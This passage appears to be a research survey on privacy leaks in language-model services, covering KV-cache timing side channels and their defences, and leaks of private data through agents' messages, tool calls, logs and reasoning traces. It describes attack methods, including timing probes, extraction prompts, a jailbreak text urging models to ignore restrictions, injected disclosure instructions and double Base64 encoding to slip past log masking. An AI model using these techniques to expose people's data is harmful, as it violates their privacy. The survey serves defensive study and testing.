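Mirage is also designed to avoid delaying ordinary users. It counts how many different continuations each user has tried after a sensitive opening and starts delaying replies at the second continuation. With one model, a first visit took 150 milliseconds and a request during an attack took 418 milliseconds. An existing attack that had recovered 92% of hidden items from an undefended server recovered 0.2% from one running Mirage.

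This works against someone who has to try many guesses, but Yan and Zhang do not claim that it hides the result of the first guess. An acquaintance who already suspects that a patient has a particular condition may need only one guess.

### The saved time reaches other requests

Even if a matching request looks slow in every respect, the machine has still done less work. *Where the Savings Go*, a preprint by Sun and Xiao (2026), examines where the saved time goes.

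Serving programs such as vLLM process a limited number of tokens in each step, normally taking requests in order of arrival, and start the next step as soon as the last one ends. If one request needs less work than expected, every request behind it moves forward by the same amount, so an observer with several requests in the queue can see the full saving in each of them.

On an otherwise idle machine, a cache hit of 1,024 tokens made each of 16 later requests finish 68 to 69 milliseconds sooner. A much smaller hit can have a bigger effect, because it can determine whether a later request finishes in one step or has to wait for the next. In one test, a hit of 16 tokens made most of the later requests finish a full step sooner, about 156 milliseconds. An observer trying to tell whether the text was in the cache had an advantage of 0.987 using the later requests' times, compared with 0.07 using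 the matching request's own time.

Sun and Xiao identify four places where the saving can surface, and do not claim that the list is complete:

| Place | What changes after a hit | What a customer may notice |
|---|---|---|
| The matching request | It finishes sooner and may cost less | Its time and its bill |
| Requests behind it | They start and finish earlier | The times of the customer's own later requests |
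| Shared state | Other stored text stays in the cache longer, and a defence may update its records | Whether the customer's own text is still in the cache, or how the defence treats a request |
| Hardware | The processor rests, then runs later steps faster | The times of later requests |

A defence that disguises the matching request closes only the first leak. Sun and Xiao tested an ideal version, which makes that request look identical to a cache miss. Later requests still gave an attacker an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99 on vLLM and SGLang, another serving program. They did not test Mirage, but it leaves the processor free to serve other requests at full speed, so the time saved by a match probably shortens the queue there too.

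The results also suggest that heavy traffic doesn't make a server safe. Sun and Xiao replayed a log of real traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud on one machine. At a quarter and half of the machine's capacity, timing a request that matched 1,024 tokens gave an advantage between −0.03 and 0.19, in line with what Pennas and colleagues saw. But the later requests gave an advantage of at least 0.98.

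Sun and Xiao calculate from the error rates up to half capacity that a "yes" is right at least 62% of the time if one candidate text in 100 is in the cache, and at least 14% of the time if one in 1,000 is. A correct "yes" reveals only that somebody sent the text recently, not who sent it. That hardly matters for a patient's record, since few people other than the clinic would send it.

### Limits of the attack

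At three quarters of capacity, the advantage fell to between 0.66 and 0.98, usually because the cache had run out of room and dropped the victim's text, leaving no hit to detect. At 90% and above, the observer's requests and the ordinary traffic together overloaded the machine. Heavy traffic is not reliable protection, because an observer can wait for a quiet period. A provider that guarantees to keep text in the cache for a set time also removes the main reason the attack fails.

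Larger steps make short texts harder to detect. On a processor whose default step was four times as large, the advantage for 1,024 tokens was between 0.14 and 0.45. Spreading requests over several machines can also help. When four machines took turns regardless of what they had stored, a single attempt gave an advantage of 0.02 to 0.11. But this loses most of the benefit of caching, since an honest request is just as unlikely to reach the machine that holds its text. When the router sent each request to the machine with the best match, as providers may do to save work, the advantage on four machines was 0.60 to 0.71 for 1,024 tokens and at least 0.90 for 4,096.

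Sun and Xiao ran all these tests on their own machines and did not measure any commercial service, where step size, routing and how long text stays in the cache would all affect the result.

### Adding noise to every reply

A service could delay every reply by a random amount without changing the order of work. KVGov, which Addagada proposed in the preprint *Governing the KV cache* (2026), adds noise with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds. According to Sun and Xiao, Addagada reports that this stopped a known attack in a simulation where a cache hit took 5 milliseconds and a miss took 50.

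The simulation compared one hit with one miss. Other requests can shift by much more than 45 milliseconds, and an observer can average several of them. Suppose the observer compares the average times of two groups of *k* replies, and a hit changes the difference between the groups by *s*. If each reply has independent noise with standard deviation σ and the machine itself adds none, the comparison gives

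advantage = 2Φ( s√k / (2√2 σ) ) − 1,

where Φ is the normal distribution function from the earlier timing example. With a shift of one full step, 156 milliseconds, and noise of 20 milliseconds, a single reply in each group already gives an advantage of 0.994. Eight replies in each group force the defender to use almost three times as much noise for the same protection.

When Sun and Xiao added KVGov's noise to their recorded times, the advantage stayed above 0.98 at up to half of capacity. On an idle machine, it fell to 0.67 only for a 256-token hit that moved later requests by 10 milliseconds.

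To reduce the advantage to 0.1, Sun and Xiao had to add random delays averaging 9 to 16 times the shift, or 0.15 to 4.9 seconds, to every reply, including those unrelated to a secret. Few users would accept the longest delays, and even the shortest could cancel out the time that caching saves. The calculation assumes that the delays are independent. Sun and Xiao leave open whether some linked delays, such as one that shifts all replies together, would do better.

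### Why a visible benefit is a signal

Sun and Xiao argue that no disguise can solve the problem completely. If other people's cached text speeds up a customer's replies, the customer can infer from the speed that the text is there. Sun and Xiao derive from this a limit on how much a customer can gain.

Let ε be the largest advantage that any group of customers within the service's rate limits can have in detecting one stored text. Suppose *k* other customers have sent that text. Let R be the range of some benefit, such as a waiting time that can never exceed two seconds. Then

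average benefit from the others' text ≤ R · k · ε.

The proof goes through those customers one at a time, replacing the text in each one's requests with fresh random text. Each replacement can change what the beneficiary sees by at most ε, since the beneficiary could detect a larger change with an advantage greater than ε. After *k* replacements, nobody else has sent the text, so the benefit is gone. The total benefit is therefore at most *k*ε.

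The average saving can't exceed 0.1 seconds if the wait is at most two seconds, five others have sent the text, and the allowed advantage is 0.01. If the allowed advantage is zero, the saving is also zero.

The result has several premises:

- The customer who benefits stays within the rate limits. Sun and Xiao leave open whether a provider could give the benefit to larger customers and still hide it from everybody else.
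- The limit on leakage holds in every situation, including when the machine is otherwise idle, and for any group of accounts within the rate limits.
- The observer doesn't use the accounts of the customers whose text is in the cache. Those customers fix the length of their replies in advance, and the timing and size of their later requests don't depend on what the replies say. Ordinary conversations break this condition, because people ask follow-up questions. Without it, their behaviour could reveal the secret even if every customer had a separate cache.
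- The time a step takes depends on the amount of work and not on the words. This excludes mixture-of-experts models, which send different tokens through different parts of the model. The attack itself still worked on one such model, with an advantage of at least 0.948 at up to half of capacity.

The result applies to benefits that depend on what other people have sent. A provider can still use its average savings to lower a fixed price for everyone, because that price is the same whether or not a particular text is in the cache.

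A provider can also reuse one customer's cached work for another without replying any sooner. Sun and Xiao describe a design for one machine that does this by releasing every reply when it would have been ready without other customers' text. The design leaks nothing if its assumptions hold, including that release times are exact and that output doesn't depend on which requests the machine processes together. The version of vLLM they used doesn't meet the second of these. The provider would save energy but lose capacity, because it knows only roughly how long the skipped work would have taken and has to wait for the longest likely time. They estimate that at full load, these pauses could use up the time saved by one 1,024-token cache hit within 0.4 to 50 seconds.

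### Separate caches and selective sharing

The simplest way to stop one customer from detecting another's text is to give each a separate cache. These caches can share the same memory. The machine adds a *salt*, a different value for each customer, to the label under which it stores the text, so that only requests with the same salt can match. Under the conditions above, Sun and Xiao conclude that separate caches for each account leak nothing between accounts.

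The drawback of separate caches is repeated work. Yan and Zhang found that they raised the median wait for the first token by about 45% on a 14-billion-parameter model at moderate load. Pennas and colleagues cite research in which up to 30% of requests began with the same text as another user's request. But 9% to 60% began with the same text as an earlier request from the same user, and separate caches can still reuse that text.

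Pennas and colleagues argue that giving every user a separate cache is unnecessary. Using an automatic tool, they found personal information in only 19% to 27% of the prompts in three collections of chats. Their system, CacheSolidarity, lets users share stored text until a second user's request matches it, then flags the text and restricts further reuse. Compared with separate caches, it achieved up to 70% more reuse and 30% lower delay.

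However, the first match already leaks information. Sun and Xiao ran the public code with its protection permanently on, after fixing a fault that left old flags in place. Later requests revealed the first match with an advantage of about 0.98. The old flags were a new channel, because a flag left by the victim's request changed how the system treated the observer's next request. Reading the flags gave an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98.

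CacheSolidarity is mainly meant to stop an attacker from rebuilding a prompt piece by piece, so its design doesn't address the stricter test of preventing a single confirmed guess. To save work, it turns protection on only when hits and misses have distinguishable response times. This choice is harder to defend, because on a busy server it could switch protection off while later requests still reveal almost every hit.

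KVGov offers a better case for selective sharing. It can share the fixed template at the start of a prompt and apply a salt from the point where the customer's own text begins. An observer can then learn only that somebody is using the template. This reveals little if thousands of companies use the same public template, but it would reveal a secret if the template belonged to a clinic for a stigmatised disease and the observer knew that only one person was using the service at the time.

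Selective sharing is reasonable for public text that goes into every prompt, such as a template, but risky for public documents that the service chooses in response to a private question. Everyone may read an article about kidney failure, but the clinic's chatbot retrieves it only when a patient has asked something relevant. Sun and Xiao tested an application that answers questions by looking up passages from 48 Wikipedia articles and adding them to the prompt. An observer who knew when the victim asked a question tried to identify which of four passages the application had retrieved first. The observer was right 97% of the time on an idle machine and 85% at half capacity, against 25% by guessing.

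### What commercial services do

According to Sun and Xiao, who checked the documentation in October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the model host Fireworks limit each cache to one organisation, workspace or account. Fireworks and vLLM's developers cite timing attacks as a reason for this separation. If the services work as documented, a clinic with its own account would not share a cache with strangers.

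This separation is only between accounts, though, and many people reach a model through someone else's account. A software company may serve 50 clinics from a single account, and a relay may resell access to customers who don't know of one another. Sun and Xiao report that their own earlier study, *KeyPooling*, and Fahey's *CacheProbe* (2026), an audit of gateways to model services, both found relays in use that merged their clients' identities. The provider sees those clients as one customer, so they can share a cache even though the provider has done what its documentation promises.

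Only the software company knows which clinic each request comes from, so Sun and Xiao recommend that providers accept a separate isolation key from whoever has that information and use it as the salt. vLLM already accepts a salt with each request.

The company still has to choose how many users share a salt. One salt for each clinic keeps the clinics' cached data separate and lets all of a clinic's patients reuse its processed instructions. One salt for each patient also protects patients from one another, but in vLLM the salt affects the label of the first block, so the machine would have to process the same instructions again for every patient.

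## Checking AI agents: reasoning, tool calls and logs behind a clean answer

A salt can stop one clinic from detecting another clinic's text in a shared cache, but it doesn't protect the copies an AI agent makes while it works. Suppose a patient asks the clinic's chatbot for a lift to Tuesday's dialysis session. A coordinating agent reads the patient's record and passes the job to a booking agent, which calls the transport firm's program, saves a confirmation and writes to a log. The patient sees "Your car will arrive at 9.40." This answer doesn't mention dialysis, but the word may be in half a dozen other places.

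El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, divide an agent system into seven channels. At the clinic, they might look like this:

| Channel | Possible content | Who may be able to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | "Your car will arrive at 9.40" | The patient, and anyone who picks up the patient's phone |
| Messages between agents | The whole record, sent along with the job | Whoever runs the receiving agent |
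| Tool arguments | "Dialysis, four hours, north entrance" | The transport firm |
| Tool results | A booking that repeats those details | The agent that made the call, and any agent it forwards the result to |
| Shared memory | A note that this patient has dialysis on Tuesdays | Every agent with access, perhaps in later conversations too |
| Reasoning and logs | "The patient has kidney failure, so the visit will be long" | Developers, support staff and the supplier of the logging service |
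| Saved files | The confirmation, with the reason for the trip | Anyone who can open the folder or its backups |

Each of these channels needs its own row in the inventory of fields that depend on the secret, because the channels have different readers. A tester who reads only the final answer checks only one of the seven rows.

### How often a clean answer hides a leak

AgentLeak is a set of 1,000 invented tasks, split equally among healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each task comes with a store of private fields, typically 29, of which only about three are needed. Two experts in the relevant profession decided which ones. A channel counts as leaking if any other field appears in it, word for word or in paraphrase.

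The researchers gave every task to five models released in 2024. Each model did each task once as a single agent and once as a pair, in which a coordinator delegated work to a second agent. This produced 4,979 usable traces, or records of everything that happened in a run. The table gives the share of traces with a leak.

| Channel | Single agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 43.2% | 27.2% |
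| Messages between agents | None exist | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | None exists | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

Adding a second agent reduced leakage in the final answer but increased it across the system as a whole. El Yagoubi and colleagues acknowledge that the final answers may have leaked less because the two agents received more structured instructions.

In 41.7% of all traces, the answer was clean but a message or the shared memory contained a leak. Among the traces that leaked somewhere, about 61% had a clean answer, so an audit of answers alone would miss them. El Yagoubi and colleagues understate the problem by describing 41.7% as the share of violations that such an audit would miss.

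Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, leaking in 3.3% of answers and 28.1% of messages. Among the other four models, GPT-4o had the highest ratio of message leaks to answer leaks, with rates of 76.8% and 17.2%. In healthcare tasks, 62.4% of traces had a clean answer but an internal leak, compared with 24.6% in corporate tasks. All five models are old, and current ones could have very different rates.

A run counts as leaking if any one of about 26 forbidden fields appears, so the 68.8% is not the chance that a particular diagnosis will leak. Most detections came from a language model acting as judge, which missed 7.4% of real leaks in a test and wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless passages. El Yagoubi and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because of the misses. But a single false alarm can mark a whole run as leaking, so the rates could also be too high. An expert reviewed 100 of the detected leaks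 and agreed with 94.

The leaks also didn't depend much on attacks. Half of the tasks included an attack, such as a poisoned document or a compromised tool. Messages leaked in 69% of the runs without an attack, 71% with a weak attack and 66% with a strong one. In a smaller test of four software frameworks for building agents, messages leaked in only 28% to 35% of runs without attacks. Attacks in the main experiment can't explain this gap, although El Yagoubi and colleagues say they do, because the 69% rate comes from runs without attacks. Some other difference between the two set-ups must have roughly doubled the rate.

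### Defences that guard only the answer

A separate test compared ways to prevent leaks, using a smaller set of tasks without attacks:

| Defence | Leaks in the answer | Leaks in internal channels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 31% |
| Instruction to protect privacy | 19% | 29% |
| Separate roles for the agents | 22% | 28% |
| PromptGuard, a filter from Meta | 8% | 29% |
| LlamaGuard, another filter from Meta | 6% | 30% |
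| Output sanitiser, which removes private data from the answer | 1% | 31% |

Without a defence, the answer leaked more often than the internal channels, whereas in the main experiment the internal channels leaked more often. The researchers had picked tasks that invite disclosure, which may explain the 48% but not why internal leaks were much rarer than in the main experiment. The rows can be compared with one another, but not with the figures for the full 4,979 traces.

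The output sanitiser failed to stop leaks inside the system because it only checks the final answer. The agents could have applied the instruction to protect privacy to everything they wrote. It cut leaks in the answer by more than half but hardly changed what the agents sent one another.

El Yagoubi and colleagues then built a program that intercepts agents' internal messages and memory entries and masks any private field the task does not require. In 120 tasks, internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%. Leaks in the answer stayed at about 8%, and the share of tasks the agents completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. With so few tasks, the true drop in completion could be anywhere from about one to eight percentage points. Most of the extra failures were in tasks where one agent needed data from another. In a further 50 tasks, blocking all private data between agents, including data the task required,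 reduced the completion rate to between 35% and 65%.

### When an internal message is a breach

A leak requires an observer who is not entitled to the secret. If the clinic runs both agents on its own server, and the same staff are allowed to read everything either agent produces, a diagnosis passed from one agent to the other reaches nobody new. In that case, the 41.7% counts messages that were longer than necessary and may include no breaches.

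El Yagoubi and colleagues largely accept this. They distinguish sharing more than the task requires from a higher risk of a later breach and from an actual breach, and say they measure the first. They defend the measure partly on legal grounds. European data protection law and American health privacy rules also limit the use of personal data inside an organisation, so an unnecessary internal copy may break the rules before any outsider sees it. They leave open how the law classifies a message between two agents.

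Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, measure something closer to a breach by recording which agents receive a private value. They followed one value through each of 485 of the AgentLeak tasks, without any attack, first with the original two agents and then with added agents that had no permission to see it. The share of tasks with an unauthorised disclosure in any channel stayed between 61% and 63%. But the value reached one of the added agents in 35% of tasks when six workers reported to one coordinator, and in 50% when seven agents formed a hierarchy with two middle managers.

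The researchers decided which agents had permission, and they counted every added agent as unauthorized. The result therefore shows how readily a value spreads to connected agents, but each operator has to work out whether those agents are outsiders. If the clinic's booking agent belongs to the transport firm, the firm is an observer and the message is a breach. The objection still holds if the clinic runs every agent and the same few people can read all the records.

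(One of their other figures needs caution. They report that the value reached some unauthorised recipient in 84% to 86% of tasks. By their definitions, each of those tasks should also count among the 61% to 63% with an unauthorised disclosure, so the two measures cannot be counting the same thing.)

How far a value spreads also depends on how the software passes information along. In the hierarchy, Ogundoyin and Ikram compared runs where an added agent was in direct contact with the agent that first had the value and runs where every added agent was at least two steps away. With AutoGen, agents send one another messages, so each agent in the chain had to repeat the value for it to travel further. The value reached an added agent in 34% of the runs with direct contact and 3% of the runs without it. With LangGraph, which keeps a shared record that later agents can consult, the figures were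 56% and 60%. Distance gave no protection there, probably because the value was already in the record.

Leakage also depends on the model. In the larger arrangements, the value reached an added agent in 57% to 66% of tasks with GPT-5-mini and 9% to 12% with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Gemini rarely forwarded identifiers such as phone numbers and dates of birth, but in the hierarchy it forwarded criminal histories in 64% of cases. A clinic's most sensitive fields are descriptions, so an average over all fields would make Gemini look safer for a clinic than it is.

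When one agent asked another to confirm, deny or restate a specific value, the question or the reply disclosed the private value in 26% of turns, compared with below 3% for every other kind of turn. The clinic could remove many such turns by having its own program check a date of birth and return only "match" or "no match" to an authorised agent. It would have to limit the number of attempts, because each answer reveals whether a guess is right.

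### A sanitiser that checks the recipient

If agents need some private data to do their work, removing all of it is too blunt. Ogundoyin and Ikram built a sanitiser called RECONS that handles each message in three steps:

1. It looks for private values, using text patterns, a program that recognises names and similar items, and a language model for anything expressed in ordinary prose.
2. It checks whether the recipient may have each value it has found.
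3. It leaves permitted values alone and disguises the rest. An account number becomes another number in the same format, a name becomes a pseudonym, and a sentence about an illness becomes a vaguer sentence. If none of this works, the sanitiser deletes the value.

They tested it on 405 tasks they had not used to develop it. These contained 34,581 places where a value was due to reach an unauthorized recipient and 303 where the recipient was authorized.

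| Method | Forbidden values still readable | Permitted values still readable |
|---|---|---|
| No sanitiser | 96.7% | Reported as 0% |
| Presidio, an open-source tool that removes personal data | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Removing every value detected | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS with a fixed list of permitted fields | 29.8% | 100% |
| RECONS with a check on the recipient | 29.25% | 94.1% |

The 0% must be an error or follow some unstated rule, because with no sanitiser every permitted value should have arrived intact. The last column also rests on little evidence, since the difference between RECONS and simple removal comes from only 10 of the 405 tasks.

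The check on the recipient contributed very little in Ogundoyin and Ikram's own figures, although they present it as their central idea. A fixed list of permitted fields, applied to every recipient, left only half a percentage point more forbidden values readable than the recipient check did and kept all the permitted ones, so most of the benefit came from having a list at all.

That may reflect the tasks, in which hardly any recipient was entitled to anything. Checking the recipient should matter more at the clinic, where the agent that books the dialysis machine needs to know the treatment but the agent that books the car does not. A fixed list would have to show the treatment to both or to neither. However, RECONS can check the recipient only when one is named, as in messages and memory look-ups. For log entries, saved files and tool arguments, which don't name one, it falls back on the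 fixed list.

The sanitiser's detector had missed 9,657 (95.5%) of the 10,116 forbidden values that were still readable after sanitisation. Another 452 were in places with no identifiable recipient, and the remaining seven were disputed results after rewriting. Simple removal uses the same detector, so it has the same weakness.

After sanitising, 56% of values that are sensitive because of their meaning, such as a diagnosis or an internal note, were still readable, compared with 23% of fixed-format identifiers and 18% of names, addresses and similar values. Tool arguments leaked more than any other channel, at 44%, compared with 25% for messages. In an early test, the detector found 85% of fixed-format identifiers in messages but only 39% of those in tool arguments, perhaps because an argument has few surrounding words to show what a number is.

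This may also be why AgentLeak's interceptor did much better, leaving leaks in only 2.4% of runs. It masked fields from a known store of private values, while RECONS had to recognise private values itself. AgentLeak counts runs with leaks, and RECONS counts individual values. The two studies also share the same tasks, so the second is not an independent confirmation of the first.

The clinic holds the records, so its program can look up each patient's condition and search for that value and its known synonyms. The program doesn't need to detect anything in tool calls, because it can pass on only the named arguments the tool requires, such as a time and a door. A free-text argument, such as "notes for the driver", would defeat this, because an agent can write anything in it.

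### What tools receive

El Yagoubi and colleagues examined tool arguments and logs on a much smaller scale than messages, with 100 tasks for each of the five models. GPT-4o-mini sent private data that the task did not require to an outside tool in 62% of tasks, and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 86%. The other three models fell in between. Each figure has a margin of error of about seven to ten percentage points, so the results cannot reliably rank models that are close together. In over 65% of the tasks, the data appeared in a tool argument or a log but not in the answer.

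Logs leaked even more often than tool arguments (85% versus 74% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet). The logs included the model's reasoning, so they recorded even values that the model reasoned about and then withheld.

In a second study, *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found few leaks through tools in ordinary use. They built a small workflow with five private items and two places where an observer might see them: the arguments of a tool call, and a tool's result that the agent repeats to the user. They ran 30 prompts designed to extract the items five times on each of five models. Depending on the model and the place, between 27% and 100% of attempts revealed at least one item. When they removed the requests for private data and kept the rest of the task, the rate was between 0% and 7%.

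The studies' results probably differ because of what each task gave the agents reason to send. In Huang and colleagues' harmless version, the agents had no need to include the private items in a tool call. El Yagoubi and colleagues built a deliberate flaw into a demonstration investment application by instructing its agents to verify a client's bank account number with a calculator tool. Each model ran once, and four of the five sent private data to a tool. Neither study establishes a general rate for tool leaks, so the clinic has to test its own prompts. It should look first for any instruction that makes an agent pass on a record "for context".

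Huang and colleagues also show that how much leaks depends on where the observer looks. With GPT-4o, 99% of attempts on the tool arguments revealed something, but only 49% revealed every item in use. Attempts on the repeated tool result revealed everything each time. In another test, where the agent answered questions from retrieved documents, 80% to 98% of attempts recovered part of the private material, but at most 21% recovered all of it. A tester who counted only complete recoveries would have recorded three of the five models as perfectly safe.

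### Reasoning traces

Many operators treat a model's reasoning trace as private. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model follows instructions to keep personal data out of it. They invented 20 people with 26 personal details each, such as age and health conditions, and eight situations, such as booking a restaurant or a doctor's appointment. The model had to decide whether to reveal each detail in each situation. It was told to use a placeholder, such as "<name>", in its reasoning instead of the real value.

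The eight reasoning models mostly ignored that instruction. Seven used a placeholder in about 1% of traces or fewer, and the best, DeepSeek-R1, used one in 5%. Real personal data appeared in 19% to 78% of traces, depending on the model. In a sample of traces with a leak, about three quarters of the labels were for simple recall, as when a model that was asked whether to reveal the user's age began by writing the age down.

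Each question named the detail, which made the model more likely to recall it. An agent with a long record and an unrelated task might mention any particular detail less often. All the models were open ones whose traces anyone can inspect, so the rates may be different for commercial services.

The reasoning trace can reach the user even if the service hides it. On average, the models continued reasoning in the answer in 5.6% of cases, and one model did so in 26%. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 used the placeholder correctly and refused to reveal the user's age, then started reasoning again in the visible answer and wrote that the user was 41. A service that separates reasoning from the answer by looking for the marker between them would have shown this text to the user.

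Someone can also ask an agent for its reasoning trace. Green and colleagues added an instruction to repeat earlier text that began like reasoning. In 25% of cases on average, this revealed at least one personal detail that a similar request for the system prompt had not.

When the researchers forced three models to reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the share of answers without an inappropriate disclosure rose by about 10 percentage points, but the share of reasoning traces that contained personal data also rose, by about 12 points. Testing only the answers would show an improvement in privacy, which holds only as long as nobody else can read the traces.

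Removing personal data from a model's reasoning before it answers can make the answer less useful. Green and colleagues paused each model after its reasoning, replaced the personal data with placeholders, and let the model write its answer from the altered text. Privacy in the answers improved by 3 percentage points on average, but the models shared 8 points less of the information they should have shared. Privacy did not improve for two models that copied details from the prompt rather than from their reasoning. An operator who only wants to keep personal data from people who read the log can avoid this loss by letting the model answer from its original reasoning and redacting the stored copy.

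### Passwords and reasoning summaries

If a service returns a summary of the reasoning, the summary is another field that can depend on the secret. In *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information*, Sam, Robey and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 scenarios in which the system prompt contains a password and confidential information. The model is allowed to reveal the information only to a user who gives the password.

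When the user gave no password or a wrong one, the answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o, o4-mini and o3 never contained either secret. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked the information once in the 500 cases. Smaller open models did worse, and Qwen-3 4B included the password itself in 36% of its answers. These figures are for ordinary requests. When the researchers wrapped the request in a standard text urging the model to ignore its restrictions, Gemini 2.5 Flash withheld both secrets 40% of the time, down from 100%.

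Sam and colleagues also report that reasoning traces frequently contain the confidential information, and they question whether services should show traces to users at all. At the time, OpenAI's interface gave no access to the traces of o3 and o4-mini, while Google's returned summaries for the Gemini models. A single reply could therefore contain both a refusal to give the password and a reasoning summary that includes it. There is little reason to expect a summary to omit the password, because it is short and is the subject of the exchange.

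Their measurements count only exact copies of the two secrets. That works well for a password, which is useless if a letter is missing. But the confidential information is a short passage, so an answer that paraphrased it would have counted as safe.

### Why masking misses values in logs

Logging services often protect secrets by searching each line for a known string and replacing it with asterisks. This hides the secret wherever that exact string appears, but leaves visible any other text from which a reader can recover it.

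A check against a list of strings misses text encoded in Base64, a common way of writing data with letters, digits and a few symbols. Base64 turns "dialysis" into "ZGlhbHlzaXM=", which anyone can convert back. Adding the encoded form to the list does not solve the problem, because Base64 converts three characters at a time and the result depends on where the word starts. With a space in front, "dialysis" becomes "IGRpYWx5c2lz", which has no long stretch in common with the first version. Encoding the text twice changes it again.

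GitHub's security guidance for Actions, its service for running automated jobs on software projects, says that redaction relies largely on finding an exact match. It advises against storing structured data, such as a block of JSON containing several passwords, as one secret. If a job printed a single password from the block, the output would not match the whole secret. The guidance also recommends registering any sensitive value that a job derives from a secret as a secret too.

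That advice helps with accidents but not with an attacker who chooses the encoding. In March 2025, someone altered tj-actions/changed-files, an add-on for GitHub Actions that more than 23,000 software projects used. The altered version collected passwords and access keys from the memory of the machine running the job, encoded them twice in base64 so that GitHub's masking did not recognise them, and printed them in the job's log. Anyone could read the logs of public projects, so the attacker did not need to send the secrets anywhere else. The altered program used the log to pass on what it had read, much as the service in Lampson's example could have used the bill.

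Language models can accidentally leak masked information by paraphrasing it. El Yagoubi and colleagues sorted 226 detected leaks by the simplest method that could find them. Only 18 contained a marker string planted by the researchers, and another 24 contained an identifier in a recognisable format. The other 184 gave the private information in different words, for example by describing a patient's diabetes without the diagnostic code in the record. On a set of test passages, searching for planted strings found 8% of the leaks, adding pattern matching and name recognition raised this to 18%, and adding a language model as judge raised it to 93%.

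Huang and colleagues found a smaller gap. They labelled 200 outputs by hand and judged that 100 leaked private information. Exact matching had found 88 of these. Their prompts asked for the private items directly, which encourages verbatim copies. The agents in AgentLeak were mostly retelling a case to one another, which is closer to what an ordinary agent's log contains.

A mask that hides only the true value can confirm a guess. Suppose a clinic's log replaces the patient's condition with asterisks wherever it appears, including in the caller's words. A caller who can read the log can name several diseases and see which one was replaced.

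It is safer for the clinic's program to record chosen facts, such as "booking made" and a random reference number, than to store whole messages and search them for secrets afterwards. This kind of log is less useful when something goes wrong, so somebody may still need a full version that far fewer people can read.

### Clues without a copy of the value

Most of the leaks described so far are reworded or encoded copies of the secret. An agent's behaviour can also depend on the secret even when it appears in no channel. Ogundoyin and Ikram looked for this by running each task twice and changing only one private value between runs.

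The researchers first asked a language model whether it could work out the value from material that did not disclose it. They tried 2,954 single channels, 3,195 pairs of channels and 172,949 pairs of agents' combined views. The model reported success 550 times, and the researchers rejected every case after checking it by hand. Often the model had picked a wrong value, or one agent already had the true value. The researchers checked only the reported successes, so they did not count anything the model missed. The test also required the exact value, so a clue that narrowed eight possible conditions to two would not have counted.

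The researchers then ignored the words and compared 33 features of each run, such as the number of tool calls. For 244 pairs in which neither run disclosed the value, they trained a classifier to tell the two versions apart. It was right 56.6% of the time after five turns, compared with 50% for chance, and did no better than chance after 20 turns. The small advantage over chance at five turns may have nothing to do with the secret, because the researchers always ran the same version of each pair first. They acknowledge this and say a proper test would randomise the order or repeat each run several times.

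The negative results are reassuring for account numbers and dates of birth, which seldom affect what an agent has to do. They are less reassuring for a diagnosis, because the clinic's agent checks the dialysis machines for one patient and the skin clinic's calendar for another. The list of tools it calls therefore reveals the department even if every argument is blank. The number of calls may reveal more. To test this, the clinic can give its agent the same request several times with each of the eight conditions, in random order, and compare which tools it calls, how often and for how long.

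## Choosing a remedy and testing it

If the clinic finds that its agent calls different tools for different conditions, it has to change the system or accept the leak. The table lists possible changes roughly from strongest to weakest. A computation that never receives the secret reveals nothing about it, however long an observer watches, whereas a limit on queries only restricts how often an observer can use the leak.

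| Remedy | What it guarantees | What it costs | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the secret out of the computation | No output depends on it | Tasks that need the secret stop working | Another input carries the same information |
| Build the output from a list of permitted fields | No unlisted field reaches the observer | Somebody has to approve every new field | A permitted field depends on the secret or holds free text |
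| Separate state by recipient | One recipient's data doesn't affect what another sees | Repeated work and less sharing | Recipients compare notes or share an account |
| Make sizes and times constant | These fields are the same for every secret | Every case takes as long as the slowest | A rare case exceeds the maximum |
| Group values into ranges | A limit on the bits that one value can reveal | Less precision, or some padding | The observer can push a value across a boundary |
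| Add noise | A limit on how much one output can shift the odds, if the noise is suitable | Less accurate results | The observer averages many outputs |
| Limit repeated queries | A limit on the number of observations | Inconvenience for honest heavy users | The observer opens more accounts |

Coverage matters as much as strength. AgentLeak's output sanitiser removed nearly every leak from the final answer but left the agents' internal leaks untouched.

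### Keeping the secret out

*AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) compared removing a secret with telling a model to leave it alone. Two small language models received a document that the user was allowed to see, along with another customer's record, which contained a made-up code and an instruction to disclose it. The models repeated the code in 3 of 16 runs without a defence, in 9 of 16 when delimiters marked the text as data, and in none when a program deleted the code before they received the text.

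Sixteen runs are too few to show that the delimiters made things worse. Zero leaks in 16 runs would also, by itself, be compatible with a leak rate of up to 17%. The deletion result is convincing because a model can't repeat a random code it never received, unless it happens to generate the same one.

Removing information can also stop an agent from doing its job. In *Indistinguishable Agents*, He, Hou and colleagues (2026) built simulated shops in which an agent buys things for a customer. The agent knows private facts that the purchase doesn't require, such as the collapse of the customer's pension fund. In the hardest version, the shop's AI assistant asks about the customer and recommends a suitable product only after hearing half of the requirements. The observer is the merchant, who receives two possible customer profiles and tries to pick the true one from everything the agent did.

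With no defence, the observer had an advantage of 0.81 and the agent completed 59% of its tasks. AirGapAgent, an existing method that removes information the task doesn't seem to need, cut the advantage to 0.01, but the agent completed only 35% of its tasks. In a second experiment, where the agent wrote messages, the same method lowered the advantage only from 0.59 to 0.54. A filter that judges what a task needs can therefore remove too much or too little.

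He and colleagues trained the agent instead. They ran it in two versions of each task that differed only in the private facts, and lowered its reward when another model could infer from its actions which version was real. The advantage fell to 0.03, and the agent completed 84% of the shopping tasks. The higher completion rate came from practice, since the same training without the privacy penalty reached 88%. The penalty therefore lowered the completion rate by about four percentage points. In the messaging experiment, an advantage of 0.19 remained.

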